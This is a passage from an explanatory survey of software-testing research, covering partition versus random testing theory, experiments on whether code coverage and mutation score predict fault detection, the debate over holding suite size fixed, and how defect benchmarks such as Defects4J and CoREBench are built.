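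Averaging also changes the result for the split into 1 and 99 inputs, which did badly because the input on its own happened not to fail. If the 8 failing inputs are equally likely to be anywhere, there is an 8% chance that the single input fails, and the split is then certain to detect the failure. Averaged over all placements, the split's chance of detecting a failure is 15.43%, compared with 15.36% for random testing.

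The comparison depends mainly on whether small subdomains are as likely to fail as large ones. This is plausible for a rarely used feature with its own code, since a programmer can make a mistake there as easily as anywhere else. It is less plausible if the small subdomains contain simple cases the programmer has already checked. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies (1998)* also defends partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect.

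### When systematic tests take longer

The comparisons so far use the same number of tests for both methods and ignore the time each test takes. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) give systematic testing every advantage except speed. They assume that subdomains are perfectly homogeneous and that the systematic tester takes exactly one test from each, in random order. Each systematic test takes c times as long as a random one because it requires program analysis. The goal is to sample subdomains that together contain a share x of all inputs. If no test fails, the program is correct on at least that share.

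The calculation is simplest when all k subdomains have the same size. After n random tests, the share of inputs in sampled subdomains is on average 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−n/k) when k is large. Random testing therefore takes about k × ln(1/(1 − x)) units of time to reach x, while systematic testing takes c × k × x. The two are equal when

c = ln(1/(1 − x)) / x

For x = 99%, this gives c = 4.65, so if a systematic test takes more than 4.65 times as long as a random test, random testing is expected to reach 99% first, even though many of its tests fall in subdomains it has already sampled. With 100 subdomains and c = 2, random testing leads until both methods reach about 80%, after 160 units of time.

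For subdomains of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on c of 1/(ex − ex²), where e is about 2.718. The limit is about 4.1 for x = 90% and 37 for x = 99%. Random testing is expected to be faster when c is above this limit, but systematic testing is not guaranteed to be faster when c is below it. In simulations with 1,000 subdomains and four size distributions, the actual break-even value of c for x = 99% never exceeded 7.

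The result changes if the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, a few subdomains were huge, most were tiny, and the errors were more likely to be in the small ones. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing would find as many errors in the same time even if each of its tests took about 100 times as long as a random one. Böhme and Paul therefore propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the expected time to reach a new subdomain at random exceeds the time a systematic test takes. If the subdomains are equal in size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the switch comes after random testing has sampled 80% of the subdomains.

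No real tool starts with the homogeneous subdomains already identified, and covering the last parts of a program usually takes longer than covering the first. Both reduce the extra time a real systematic method can take and still beat random testing. On the other hand, the model is based on uniform random inputs, which real generators rarely produce.

### What this predicts for coverage

None of these results guarantees that a suite chosen for coverage will detect more faults than a random suite of the same size. The proportional sampling theorem does not guarantee it, because a coverage criterion requires one test per goal regardless of how many inputs meet that goal. The theorem also requires subdomains that do not overlap. Hamlet and Taylor note that when subdomains overlap, tests for different goals may fall in the same intersection, which helps only if the failure rate there is high.

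The fee function shows how small the effect can be. Suppose parcels weigh 1 to 20 kg in whole kilograms and go to either a member or a non-member. Of these 40 inputs, only the 10 kg parcel for a non-member triggers the fault. Branch coverage has four goals, each met by 20 inputs, and the failing input meets two of them. One random test for each goal detects the fault with probability 1 − (19/20)², or 9.8%. Four tests drawn at random from all 40 inputs detect it with probability 9.6%.

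Coverage can also do worse than random testing. If the comparison is corrected and parcels can weigh up to 40 kg, but the programmer forgot the rule against parcels over 30 kg, then 20 of the 80 inputs fail, all of them on the branch for heavy parcels. Four random tests detect this fault with probability 68%, compared with 62% for one test per branch goal, because one of those four tests has to use a light parcel, which can't reveal the fault.

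A criterion that required a test at the exact limit in each comparison would be much more likely to detect the original fault. Its subdomain for the weight rule would contain two inputs, a 10 kg parcel for a member and one for a non-member. One of these inputs fails, so a test picked at random from the two would have a 50% chance of detecting the fault.

Branch coverage has the same kind of advantage when the fault is in code that few inputs reach. Böhme and Paul mention a branch that runs only if a variable equals 780234. If the variable is a 32-bit integer and every value is equally likely, a random test takes that branch about once in 4.3 billion tries. Branch coverage requires a test that takes it. That test is certain to expose the fault if the code on the branch always fails, but it is no more useful than any other single input if the fault is somewhere else.

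## Experiments on seeded faults with suite size held fixed

The theory does not settle how coverage and fault detection are related in real programs, so researchers have measured the relationship in experiments. Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve such studies and found that ten used the same general design:

1. Make faulty versions of a program by planting faults by hand, restoring old faults that developers had fixed, or generating mutants.
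2. Draw many test suites from a large pool of test cases, stopping when each suite reaches a chosen size or a chosen coverage.
3. Measure each suite's coverage if its size was fixed, or its size if its coverage was fixed.
4. Measure each suite's effectiveness as the share of faulty versions it detects.

The researchers then check whether suites with higher coverage also tend to be more effective.

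### Why suite size matters

Adding a test to a suite can raise its coverage and the number of faults it detects, but cannot lower either. Both therefore rise as suites grow, even if coverage itself has no effect on fault detection.

The fee function shows this on a small scale. The example uses the corrected version, its five mutants and a pool of four tests: a 12 kg, a 10 kg and a 3 kg parcel for a non-member, and a 3 kg parcel for a member. The table averages results over every suite of one, two or three tests from this pool.

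| Tests in the suite | Possible suites | Average statement coverage | Average mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 79% | 45% |
| 2 | 6 | 89% | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 96% | 85% |

Going from one test to two raises the average mutation score by 22 percentage points. Coverage matters much less among suites of the same size. Of the six suites with two tests, the two with full statement coverage kill 70% of the mutants on average, and the other four kill 65%. An experiment that mixed suites of all sizes would show a strong link between coverage and mutation score, but most of it would come from the extra tests.

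Several of the experiments report the strength of the link as Kendall's τ, which compares suites two at a time. It is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage is also more effective, minus the share in which it is less effective. If there are no ties, a τ of 1 means that coverage ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 means 75% of pairs, and 0 means 50%, which is no better than chance.

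### Small programs and gains at high coverage

The early experiments used very small programs. Frankl and Weiss (1993), in *An experimental comparison of the effectiveness of branch testing and data flow testing*, studied nine Pascal programs of at most 78 lines. Each program had one existing error, so this was not strictly an experiment on seeded faults. The chance of exposing the error rose strongly with data-flow coverage in only four of the nine programs. It rose with branch coverage in four programs, but more weakly.

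Hutchins, Foster and colleagues (1994), in *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*, planted 130 faults in seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Ten people wrote the faults to imitate mistakes they had seen in real programs. The experimenters discarded more than 55 other faults that almost no test in the pool detected and more than 113 that too many tests detected, because neither kind would have shown differences between testing methods.

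They generated about 5,000 suites per criterion for each faulty program by drawing tests at random and keeping a test only if it raised coverage. They then compared these suites with purely random suites of the same size. One of their criteria was a strict form of branch coverage that also counts the outcomes of conditions inside a decision:

| Branch coverage reached | Average suite size | Suites that detected the fault | Improvement over random suites of the same size |
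|---|---|---|---|
| 91–93% | 7.6 | 28% | 40% |
| 95–97% | 9.7 | 35% | 50% |
| 99–100% | 12.6 | 46% | 75% |

These averages exclude 24 faults that nearly every suite missed, however the experimenters chose the tests. Random suites needed 163% more tests to match suites with 99–100% coverage. A data-flow criterion similar to all-uses gave comparable results at that coverage level, with a 51% detection rate and a 68% improvement over random suites.

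Full coverage was still an unreliable sign that a suite would find a particular fault. For the 31 faults that suited the data-flow criterion best, the share of suites with full coverage that detected the fault ranged from 19% to 100%. Both criteria did worse than random selection on nine other faults. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that low coverage is good evidence of inadequate testing, but that full coverage does not reliably show that a suite is adequate.

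The experiment measures the benefit of choosing each test because it adds coverage. Judging an existing suite by its coverage percentage is a different problem, because its tests may have been chosen for other reasons.

Other researchers also found that most of the improvement came at high coverage. Frankl and Iakounenko (1998), in *Further Empirical Studies of Test Effectiveness*, tested eight versions of an antenna configuration program written for the European Space Agency, each with more than 10,000 lines of C. According to Inozemtseva and Holmes, effectiveness increased only slightly until coverage was high. They report a similar result from a 1997 experiment by Frankl, Weiss and Hu, in which coverage made no difference below 80% and only a small difference above it. This may be because the last goals a suite meets are often in code that few tests reach, where coverage has its clearest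 theoretical advantage.

### Disagreement about the effect of size

Briand and Pfahl (1999), in *Using simulation for assessing the real impact of test coverage on defect coverage*, asked whether coverage affects fault detection beyond the effect of running more tests. They applied simulation to published data from a program of about 4,000 lines and found no support for a causal link, as none of the four kinds of coverage they examined was related to fault detection independently of test suite size.

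Namin and Andrews reached a more favourable conclusion in 2009, using C and C++ programs of up to 5,680 lines. They found that both suite size and coverage helped to predict effectiveness, though the relationship was not linear and the correlations were not always strong. They also noted that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage could not be obtained in practice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of coverage.

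The link between coverage and fault detection also depends on the kind of test. In a 2005 experiment by Cai and Lyu, block coverage (which counts stretches of code that always run together) explained 78% of the variation in the number of mutants killed when all tests were included. It explained 94% for tests of exceptional conditions but less than 5% for tests of normal operation.

In 2013, Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, in *Comparing Non-adequate Test Suites using Coverage Criteria*, extended the method to larger programs of up to 72,490 lines. When they ignored suite size, τ between coverage and mutation score ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. In the four large programs, where developers had written the tests, suite size alone predicted mutation score about as well as coverage or better, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.96. It was a much weaker predictor in the small programs, where tools had generated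 the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes took this as a sign that coverage predicts effectiveness in real systems largely because it increases with suite size.

### Five large Java programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested that suspicion on five open-source Java programs: Apache POI (a library for Microsoft documents), Closure (a JavaScript compiler), HSQLDB (a database), JFreeChart (a charting library) and Joda Time (a date and time library). The largest had about 724,000 lines of code. They made 31,000 suites by drawing random subsets of each project's own tests, 1,000 at each size the project had enough tests for. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests.

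They measured every suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which is closely related to MC/DC. The tool PIT produced between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants per program.

They scored effectiveness in two ways. Raw effectiveness is the ordinary mutation score, excluding equivalent mutants. Normalised effectiveness is the number of mutants killed divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants on lines that the suite runs.

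Suppose a program has 100 such mutants. Suite A covers 50 and kills 40 of them, while suite B covers 60 and kills 42. Suite B has the higher raw effectiveness, 42% against 40%, because it reaches more of the program. Suite A has the higher normalised effectiveness, 80% against 70%, because it tests the code it reaches more thoroughly. The two measures are linked by

raw effectiveness = share of mutants covered × normalised effectiveness

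The first factor on the right is close to statement coverage if the mutants are spread evenly over the statements. Raw effectiveness will therefore probably rise with coverage unless the second factor falls enough to cancel the gain.

### What happened when size was fixed

With size ignored, most of the correlations were high. The table gives them for statement coverage:

| Program | Tests in the full suite | Statement coverage of the full suite | τ with raw effectiveness | τ with normalised effectiveness |
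|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 27% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 54% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB is the exception. Its higher-coverage suites killed more mutants in total but a smaller share of the mutants they covered, because they included tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

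Inozemtseva and Holmes then repeated the calculation separately for each suite size. The correlation fell in every case, but by very different amounts. It dropped to roughly zero on both measures of effectiveness in Joda Time and on the normalised measure in Closure. In Apache POI, the correlation with raw effectiveness fell only from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. At those values, coverage would still rank about 73% to 93% of pairs of equal-sized suites correctly, which Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge is useful information. With size fixed, they generally found low correlations with normalised effectiveness and moderate ones with raw effectiveness.

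The type of coverage made little difference. In plots of coverage against normalised effectiveness, the three types form similar clouds of points, even within a single project and suite size. Each pair of types also had a τ of 0.91 or 0.92 across all the suites, but this is weaker evidence, because pooling suites of every size from every project would make almost any two types of coverage correlate strongly.

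They concluded that coverage helps find parts of a program that need more tests, but that a fixed percentage is a poor target for quality. They also advised developers to prefer the simpler coverage measures, which give much the same information with less effort.

### How far the result reaches

Normalised effectiveness has a weakness as a measure of a suite's quality. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* describes hypothetical tests that kill every mutant they cover.

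Every suite made of such tests would have a normalised effectiveness of 100%, whether it ran 1% of the program or all of it, so coverage could not correlate with the score. A low correlation on this measure therefore means that suites with higher coverage are no more thorough in testing the code they reach, not that coverage is useless. Contrary to the same critique, the correlation fell on the raw measure as well as the normalised one.

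Among several other limits, Inozemtseva and Holmes note that they took a shortcut by excluding every mutant the full suite missed. If developers often test for off-by-one errors, for example, mutants that imitate those errors are more likely than others to stay in the count, so the remaining mutants are no longer a random sample.

There may be another problem with the mutants. HSQLDB's full suite runs only 27% of the program's statements but kills 99.6% of the mutants. A test cannot kill a mutant it does not run, so either nearly all the mutants are in code the suite covers, or the coverage tool and the mutation tool processed different parts of the program.

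Few of the random suites reached the very high coverage at which the earlier experiments found the largest gains. In four of the five programs, even the full suite covers at most 76% of the statements, so no subset of it could reach the range above 90% that Hutchins and colleagues studied. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that most developers can't reach such levels, so a benefit that appears only there would be of little use to them. This is fair for large programs, but not for small ones that a few tests can cover completely.

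The same limit weakens their suggestion that the aviation rule requiring MC/DC may add cost without adding quality. The full suites had modified condition coverage of 9% to 70%, so no suite in the experiment would satisfy such a rule.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that experimenters should not hold suite size fixed in this way.

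### One suite from each of about 200 projects

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) presented results in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* that seemed to conflict with those findings. They argued that developers usually have one suite for a program and want to know whether it needs more work, rather than having to choose between several.

Gopinath and colleagues began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had tests. After discarding projects that failed to build, failed their own tests or took too long, they had both statement coverage and a mutation score for 232. Most of these projects were far smaller than the five that Inozemtseva and Holmes used, and the median had fewer than 1,000 lines of code. Each project contributed one data point, from the suite its developers had written. They then repeated the analysis with suites from Randoop,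 a tool that generates tests at random and uses the results of earlier calls to guide later ones.

| Coverage type | R², developers' suites | τ, developers' suites | R², Randoop suites | τ, Randoop suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Block | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Statement coverage was the best predictor for both kinds of suite. The fitted line for developers' suites was

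mutation score = 0.87 × statement coverage

so a project with 50% statement coverage would be expected to kill about 44% of its mutants. Project size and complexity did not improve the prediction.

The R² of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it appears. R² normally measures how much better a model predicts than simply guessing the average, but Gopinath and colleagues forced their line through zero, and their published figures match a version of R² that compares the model with guessing zero for every project. Suppose every project had 50% coverage, and half had a mutation score of 40% and half of 60%. Nobody could tell from coverage which projects had the better tests, yet this version of R² would be 0.96. Kendall's τ does not have this problem, and its value of 0.82 still indicates a strong relationship.

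Gopinath and colleagues explain the success of statement coverage with a simple model. If each statement yields the same number of mutants, and a suite kills every mutant it runs, the mutation score equals statement coverage. Branch coverage matches the score less closely because it counts a branch with one statement the same as a branch with twenty. Their data support the first assumption, since the number of statements in a project closely predicted the number of mutants. But statement coverage may therefore have outperformed branch coverage because of the way PIT places mutants.

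### Two different questions

Gopinath and colleagues compare different projects to see whether those with higher coverage also have higher mutation scores. Inozemtseva and Holmes instead compare suites of equal size for one program to see whether those with higher coverage are more effective.

Both can be right. Suppose the 100-test suites for one program cover 20% to 24% of its statements and kill 17% to 21% of its mutants, while those for a second program cover 80% to 84% and kill 70% to 74%. Suppose also that coverage and kill rate are uncorrelated among the suites for each program. Coverage would then predict effectiveness very well when comparing a suite from one program with a suite from the other, but not at all when comparing suites for the same program.

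Suite size also means something different in each comparison. A hundred tests may be plenty for a 700-line program and very few for Closure, so absolute suite size should not be expected to predict much across projects. Gopinath and colleagues found that including it did not improve predictions from statement coverage, though it did improve those from branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes caution that size may have seemed unimportant only because it overlaps with coverage, which was already in the model.

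A note on the web page for *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* attributes the apparent conflict to normalisation, because dividing by the number of covered mutants is meant to remove the effect of coverage. Normalisation explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain the drop in Joda Time's raw correlation from 0.85 to about zero.

The range of coverage also affects the correlation. The 232 projects included suites that ran almost none of the code and suites that ran almost all of it, and suites that far apart are easy to rank. When Gopinath and colleagues kept only the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, τ fell from 0.82 to 0.46, the bottom of the range that Inozemtseva and Holmes found for Apache POI with suite size fixed.

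## Whether suite size should be held fixed

Inozemtseva and Holmes held suite size fixed because larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and better fault detection. This control matters in practice because counting tests takes almost no effort. If coverage is useful only because it rises with the number of tests, a developer could ignore the coverage report and write more tests. Later researchers applied the same control to real faults, and others then argued that controlling for size gives misleading results.

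### Mutation score and real faults

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence for fixing size. It examines mutation score, not coverage, using 231 faults in five Java programs and 68 in four C programs. The faults come from Defects4J and CoREBench, two collections of real mistakes that developers later fixed. For each fault, the researchers combined the developers' tests with many automatically generated ones. From this pool they drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool, and another 10,000 of random size up to 20% of the pool.

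When suite size varied, most correlations between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. At a fixed size, they were between about 0.05 and 0.20. Results were similar for the C and Java programs, and for the developers' tests alone.

Some experiments, including Inozemtseva and Holmes's, measure effectiveness by mutation score. Even if coverage predicts mutation score among suites of equal size, it may not predict how well those suites detect real faults.

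Papadakis and colleagues nevertheless found mutants useful for improving a suite. They ranked suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all the suites of that size. The top tenth detected the fault significantly more often for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average gain was 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. In their regression models, size and mutation score together predicted detection better than either alone.

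They attribute the weak correlations to how few mutants resemble any given fault. They scored each mutant from 0 to 1 by how closely the tests that kill it match the tests that detect the fault. For half the faults, the best match scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. The mutation score gives every mutant equal weight, so it mostly reflects mutants that have little to do with the fault.

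### What counts as one test

The main reply came in 2020 from Yiqun Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, a group with members from both sides of the 2014 disagreement. (This is not the Chen who studied proportional sampling.) They argue that developers do not aim for a number of tests and cannot know whether a program needs 10 or 1,000. A coverage criterion, despite its faults, gives them specific goals. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* adds that testing budgets usually limit time, not the number of tests.

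The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much testing a suite does. One test method may run a few instructions and another may run millions, and a method may contain one assertion or many. Putting the fee function's four tests into one method with four assertions would reduce the suite's size from four to one without changing its coverage or the faults it detects. Copying every test would double the size, again without changing either. In their 2016 slides *Code Coverage is a Strong Predictor of Test Suite Effectiveness in the Real World*, Gopinath and Ahmed concluded that suite sizes are not comparable even for the same program.

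Drawing tests at random doesn't resemble the way people or tools produce them either. Randoop's tests, for example, are not independent, since each depends on earlier ones. Random draws from a whole project also mix tests of unrelated code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) avoided this mixing by sampling tests written for individual methods. They found little evidence that size was a dominant confounder for tests written by language models.

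These objections limit what developers can learn from the fixed-size experiments, but they do not explain the weak correlations. Differences between tests should, if anything, strengthen the correlation between coverage and fault detection, because among suites with the same number of tests, those with longer tests will usually run more code and probably detect more faults.

### Three causal explanations

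Papadakis and colleagues call suite size a confounder, a factor that influences two others and makes them rise together even if neither affects the other. Holding a confounder fixed removes this misleading correlation. If the factor is instead a mediator, through which one thing affects another, holding it fixed can remove part of the effect under study.

Chen and colleagues point out that a drop in correlation does not show which of the two is present. Adding tests might improve fault detection partly by raising coverage, which would make coverage a mediator. Size can also be a mediator if a developer raises coverage by adding tests and those tests find faults. Chen and colleagues describe three causal explanations that would all fit the observed drop:

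| Explanation | What happens | Effect of comparing only suites of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Size comes first | Adding tests raises both coverage and fault detection | Removes a misleading correlation |
| Coverage comes first | A developer adds tests to raise coverage, and the larger suite finds more faults | May hide part of the benefit of aiming for coverage |
| The wish for good tests comes first | A developer who wants effective tests writes more of them, covers more code and finds more faults | Does not remove the influence of the developer's aims |

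If a developer's only test of the corrected fee function uses a 12 kg parcel for a non-member, the coverage report shows that no test runs the line that sets the fee to 0. The developer therefore adds a test with a 3 kg parcel for a member. Statement coverage rises from 5/6 to 6/6, and the suite kills three of the five mutants instead of two. Anyone who compares only suites of equal size will miss this gain from following the report, because the new suite has two tests and the old one has one.

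In the random-draw experiments, the researcher chooses a suite size before drawing the tests, so coverage cannot have influenced the size. Fixing size is therefore a reasonable way to check whether coverage gives extra information about randomly drawn suites. It does not tell a developer whether to write a test for a line that no test has run.

### Why the correlations have a ceiling

Papadakis and colleagues correlated a suite's mutation score with whether the suite detected a given fault. Chen and colleagues show that, because this outcome is binary, the correlation stays well below 1 even when the score predicts the outcome perfectly.

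Suppose every suite with a mutation score above 70% detects the fault and every other suite misses it. The score then separates the two groups perfectly, but Pearson's correlation, one of the two measures Papadakis and colleagues used, reaches 1 only if all the points lie on one upward-sloping line. Here they lie on two horizontal lines, one for suites that detect the fault and one for suites that miss it.

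If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a share p of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is about 0.80 when p is 0.5, 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.27 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A researcher who applies the usual labels for correlations would therefore call a perfect predictor of a rare outcome weak. Kendall's τ has a similar problem. In the version that adjusts for ties, its ceiling is √(2p(1 − p)) if all the scores differ, which is 0.71 when p is 0.5 and 0.42 when p is 0.1.

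The value of p depends on the size of the suite and the number of tests in the pool that detect the fault. If K of the N tests in the pool detect it, the number of detecting tests in a random suite of n tests follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that the suite contains at least one is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b tests from a. The fraction is the share of possible suites that contain no detecting test. In the fee function's pool of four tests, only the 10 kg parcel for a non-member detects the faulty comparison. There are six possible suites of two tests, and three of them leave that test out, so p is 50%.

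#### The fault Closure-100

Chen and colleagues apply both formulas to Closure-100, a Defects4J fault in the Closure compiler. Its pool contains 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect the fault. A suite with 10% of the pool, about 607 tests, has a 90% chance of omitting any given detecting test. The chance that it omits all 23 is roughly 0.9^23, or 9%. The suite therefore detects the fault with probability 0.91, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.56.

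The table gives the correlations that Chen and colleagues observed between mutation score and detection. The probabilities and ceilings come from the two formulas.

| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Probability of detection | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters, but it stays between 55% and 60% of the ceiling. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the shrinking number of suites that miss the fault, not from mutation score becoming a worse predictor.

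The ceiling does not fully explain the weaker correlation at a fixed size. When suite size varied at random up to 20% of the pool, 78% of the suites detected the fault. The ceiling at that rate is about 0.71, and the observed correlation was 0.70. At a fixed size, the correlation was much weaker relative to its ceiling. This comparison is rough, because the scores may not follow a normal distribution, and Chen and colleagues warn that dividing a correlation by its ceiling has no statistical guarantee.

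#### Faults that are very easy or very hard to detect

Two other faults show how much the results depend on the pool:

| Fault | Tests that detect it | Observed correlation at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the pool | Observed correlation with random size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 (42%) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Lang-51 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.57, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.39 |

For Chart-24, a suite containing 5% of the test pool is practically certain to include a test that detects the fault. If all 10,000 suites detect a fault, the correlation is undefined because detection doesn't vary, and Chen and colleagues record it as 0. A zero recorded for this reason is not evidence that mutation score is a bad predictor.

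Fixing the suite size raised the correlation for Lang-51. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against confounding by size, because confounding should have made the correlation fall for every fault. They explain the rise by noting that when only one test detects the fault, the ceiling on the correlation is highest for suites containing half the pool, and the random sizes went no higher than 20%. The ceiling is approximate, since the formula gives 0.47 for suites with 5% of the pool and the observed correlation is 0.57. The scores for this fault therefore cannot have followed a normal distribution.

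For about 30% of the 231 faults, only one test in the pool detects the fault. At 11 of the 20 fixed suite sizes, most faults had a detection probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a median correlation across faults partly reflects how easy the faults were to detect.

This criticism applies to Papadakis and colleagues but not to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed rather than a yes-or-no outcome. A different objection from Chen and colleagues applies to both. When two variables are closely related, fixing one leaves the other little room to vary. If size completely determined coverage, all suites of equal size would have the same coverage, and there would be nothing to correlate. A low correlation at a fixed size may therefore mean only that the suites had similar coverage. It still implies that small differences in coverage are a poor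 basis for choosing between suites of equal size.

### Adding tests to meet new goals

Chen and colleagues propose a different experiment that accounts for suite size without aiming for a particular size. They start with an empty suite and go through the tests in random order, adding each one that meets at least one new goal, such as running a new part of the code or killing another mutant, until no goals remain. After each addition, they check whether the suite detects the fault and compare the result with the chance that a random suite of the same size would detect it, which they calculate with the hypergeometric formula.

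They ran this 100 times for each of the 231 Defects4J faults, this time using only the developers' tests. On average, suites built by coverage detected the fault more often than random suites of equal size. Until they reached full coverage, they also did at least as well as suites built by mutation score. Because size was equal, the advantage over random suites came from choosing tests that run new code, not from running more tests.

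Killing every mutant takes many more tests than reaching full coverage. The larger suite detects more faults, but that comparison alone does not show whether the mutants helped or just led to more tests. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two ways of adding tests after reaching full coverage. They either kept building new full-coverage suites and combining them with the first, or switched to adding tests that killed mutants. Switching to mutants gave the highest chance of detection at every step, so the mutants improved detection beyond what extra tests chosen by coverage achieved.

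They also reduced suites that detected a fault to smaller ones that met all the same goals. Suites reduced by coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the fault, while most of those reduced by mutation score still detected it. The Google Testing Blog's recoverable-error example shows the same risk. A developer can therefore use coverage to decide which test to add next, but should not delete a test just because it adds no coverage.

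#### Probabilistic coupling

Chen and colleagues introduced probabilistic coupling to measure how well a goal leads to a particular fault. It is the probability that a test meeting the goal detects the fault.

In the fee function's pool of four tests, three make the faulty weight decision false, and one of these three detects the fault. A test chosen to take that branch therefore has a one in three chance of finding the fault. This makes their coupling 1/3, and no branch in the function has a higher value. One mutant of the faulty function changes "over 10" to "10 or more". Only the 10 kg test for a non-member gives a different result on this mutant, and that test also detects the fault. A test chosen to kill the mutant is therefore certain to find the fault, so the coupling is 1.

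For each fault, Chen and colleagues use the highest coupling of any goal. They found that this figure closely approximates the chance that a suite meeting all the goals will detect the fault. Using the highest value also avoids the dilution that Papadakis and colleagues identified, because the many mutants unrelated to the fault do not lower it.

### The limits of choosing from existing tests

The selection experiment also controls for size by counting tests. Chen and colleagues consider that count an unreliable measure of testing effort, but used it to stay consistent with earlier work. A long test of the whole system is more likely to run new code than a short test of one function, so selecting by coverage may favour tests that take longer to run. Some of the advantage over random selection could therefore come from extra running time. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring running time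 directly and giving automatic test generators equal time budgets.

Defects4J includes only faults that at least one developer-written test exposes, so the pool of developers' tests always contains one with the right input and an assertion that fails on the wrong result. The experiment therefore shows that coverage helps to find this test among the others, but it cannot show that a developer trying to raise coverage would have written the test or included a strong enough assertion.

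Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) agree in *Test suite effectiveness metric evaluation* that researchers should not fix suite size. They also object to experiments that consider one known fault at a time, because a suite that misses that fault may detect unrecorded faults and so is not necessarily worse. They therefore compared each of 361 developer-written suites with a copy that lacked the tests exposing the known fault. The complete suite must be at least as good as the copy, and it detects one more fault.

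On average across projects, the complete suite had the higher mutation score in about 80% of cases. It had higher statement or branch coverage less often, and for 49 faults all three measures were the same for both suites. Comparing suites this way avoids the problem of unknown faults, but it brings back the problem that led researchers to fix size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting the tests would rank every pair correctly, because the complete suite always has more.

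## Coverage and real faults in defect benchmarks

Tools can produce thousands of mutants, but programmers' own mistakes may occur in different places from where the tools put mutants. To study real faults, researchers use a defect benchmark, a collection of past faults that anyone can run tests against. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) argue in *Defects4J* that testing research uses real faults too rarely, partly because they are difficult to extract and reproduce.

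### How researchers build a benchmark

Each fault in a benchmark comes with a faulty version of the program, a fixed version and at least one triggering test, which fails on the faulty version because of the fault and passes on the fixed version. For the fee function, the faulty version charges the higher fee for parcels over 10 kg and the fixed version charges it for parcels of 10 kg or more, so a test with a 10 kg parcel for a non-member triggers the fault.

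Defects4J began with five Java programs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, describe how they collected its faults. A script searched each program's history for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, for example by citing a number from the bug tracker. The researchers then discarded most of the candidates:

| Requirement | Candidates left |
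|---|---|
| A developer marked the change as a fix | 1,179 |
| The code and tests compile | 836 |
| A test reproduces the fault | 437 |
| The researchers can isolate the fix | 357 |

The last step matters because developers often combine a fix with new features or code cleanup. The researchers separated these changes by hand, then made the faulty version by undoing only the fix, so the two versions have no other differences.

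CoREBench, which Böhme and Roychoudhury published in 2014, contains 70 faults from four C projects: Coreutils, Findutils, Grep and Make. For each fault, it also identifies the change that introduced it. A test passes before that change, fails after it and passes again after the fix. CoREBench therefore contains only regressions, faults that broke something that had worked.

Both benchmarks leave out faults that nobody has found and faults that developers fixed without a suitable test. Faults that are hard to reproduce automatically, such as timing-dependent ones, are probably underrepresented. Faults that a developer's tests catch before the code is committed are also unlikely to appear. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to study how existing tests miss faults, but not to measure what share of all faults those tests catch.

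### When the test that exposes a fault adds no coverage

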